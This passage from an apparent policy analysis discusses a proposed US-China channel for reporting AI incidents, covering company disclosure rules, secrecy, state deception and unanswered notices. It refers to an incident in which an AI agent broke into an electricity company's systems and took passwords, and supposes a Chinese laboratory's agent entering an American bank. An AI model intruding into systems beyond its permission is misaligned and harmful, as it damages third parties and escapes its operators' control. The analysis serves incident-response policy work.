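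The maritime talks are an awkward model because China suspended them for more than a year after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, though their return supports Godek and Elmgren's view that such talks can last. It would be safer to keep the emergency line separate from the meetings, so that duty officers would still staff it if China cancelled a meeting. Officials could use the meetings to agree on definitions and review past incidents.

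Al-Sayed sees a benefit in the short, formatted messages that the nuclear centres use, because drafting the format would force both governments to think through technical and organisational questions. For example, including the question "Has the system stopped?" would require someone to find out how to answer it. But she considers such a channel pointless without regulation of AI companies. The timetable supports her at least on reporting, because even a perfect line between the capitals would have carried no message about the incident until the company disclosed it.

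The proposals differ mostly over where to begin. The longest delays in 2026 came before any government had anything to send, which suggests starting with a rule that American companies report break-ins abroad within hours. That would save more time than a faster link to Beijing, and Washington could adopt it without China's agreement. The Trump administration may resist, since it has tried to keep regulation light. But a domestic rule would be compatible with the position of Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, who wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

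### Secrets, deception and silence

Notices could give away secrets. An American message about the electricity company would reveal something to Beijing about what an unreleased model can do, and the Chinese reply might confirm which of the company's defences had failed. This is a fairly small worry for the American side, because its companies have already published a good deal. Anthropic released a transcript of its most serious case so that others could study it. A notice could contain much less, and the victim's own computers would already have recorded some of it. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the wider dialogue remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, and similar restraint would suit the notices. Beijing has more to lose, since Chinese companies have not made comparable disclosures and China's armed forces prize secrecy. It would probably accept a short form more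 readily than an open-ended duty to explain.

Deception is harder to deal with. Lonergan points out that the planned dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement as a warning. During Xi's visit to Washington that year, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The agreement soon failed, and neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

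The best reply is to ask only for facts that the receiver can check, and not about intent. A government that lies about which machines it entered risks discovery within days, and the other government would then trust its next notice less. This would not stop a patient attacker, who could admit to one break-in, give up that access and keep another that the victim had not found. Chinese engineers would therefore still have to search the rest of the network, but they would know from the notice where to start.

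Beijing may still not answer, as during the balloon incident. This matters less for a written notice than for a telephone call, because a notice can achieve much of its purpose without a reply. Once a Chinese official has read that the agent has stopped and which passwords it took, the electricity company can change them and the leadership can reassess how likely an attack is, even if nobody in Beijing is yet allowed to speak to an American. Washington would not know the result, which is a good reason to include the confirmation of receipt that Christian Ruhl proposed.

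A written format helps much less when a Chinese system causes the accident. If an AI agent from a Shanghai laboratory entered an American bank's systems, Beijing would have to send the first message, and the officials who hesitate to answer a call would be unlikely to admit involvement before the leadership approved it. The Americans might wait two days. They should not treat that silence as strong evidence of an attack, since an accident would probably produce it too. Beijing could shorten the wait by authorising a duty officer in advance to send a bare notice that a Chinese system may be involved and that an investigation has begun.
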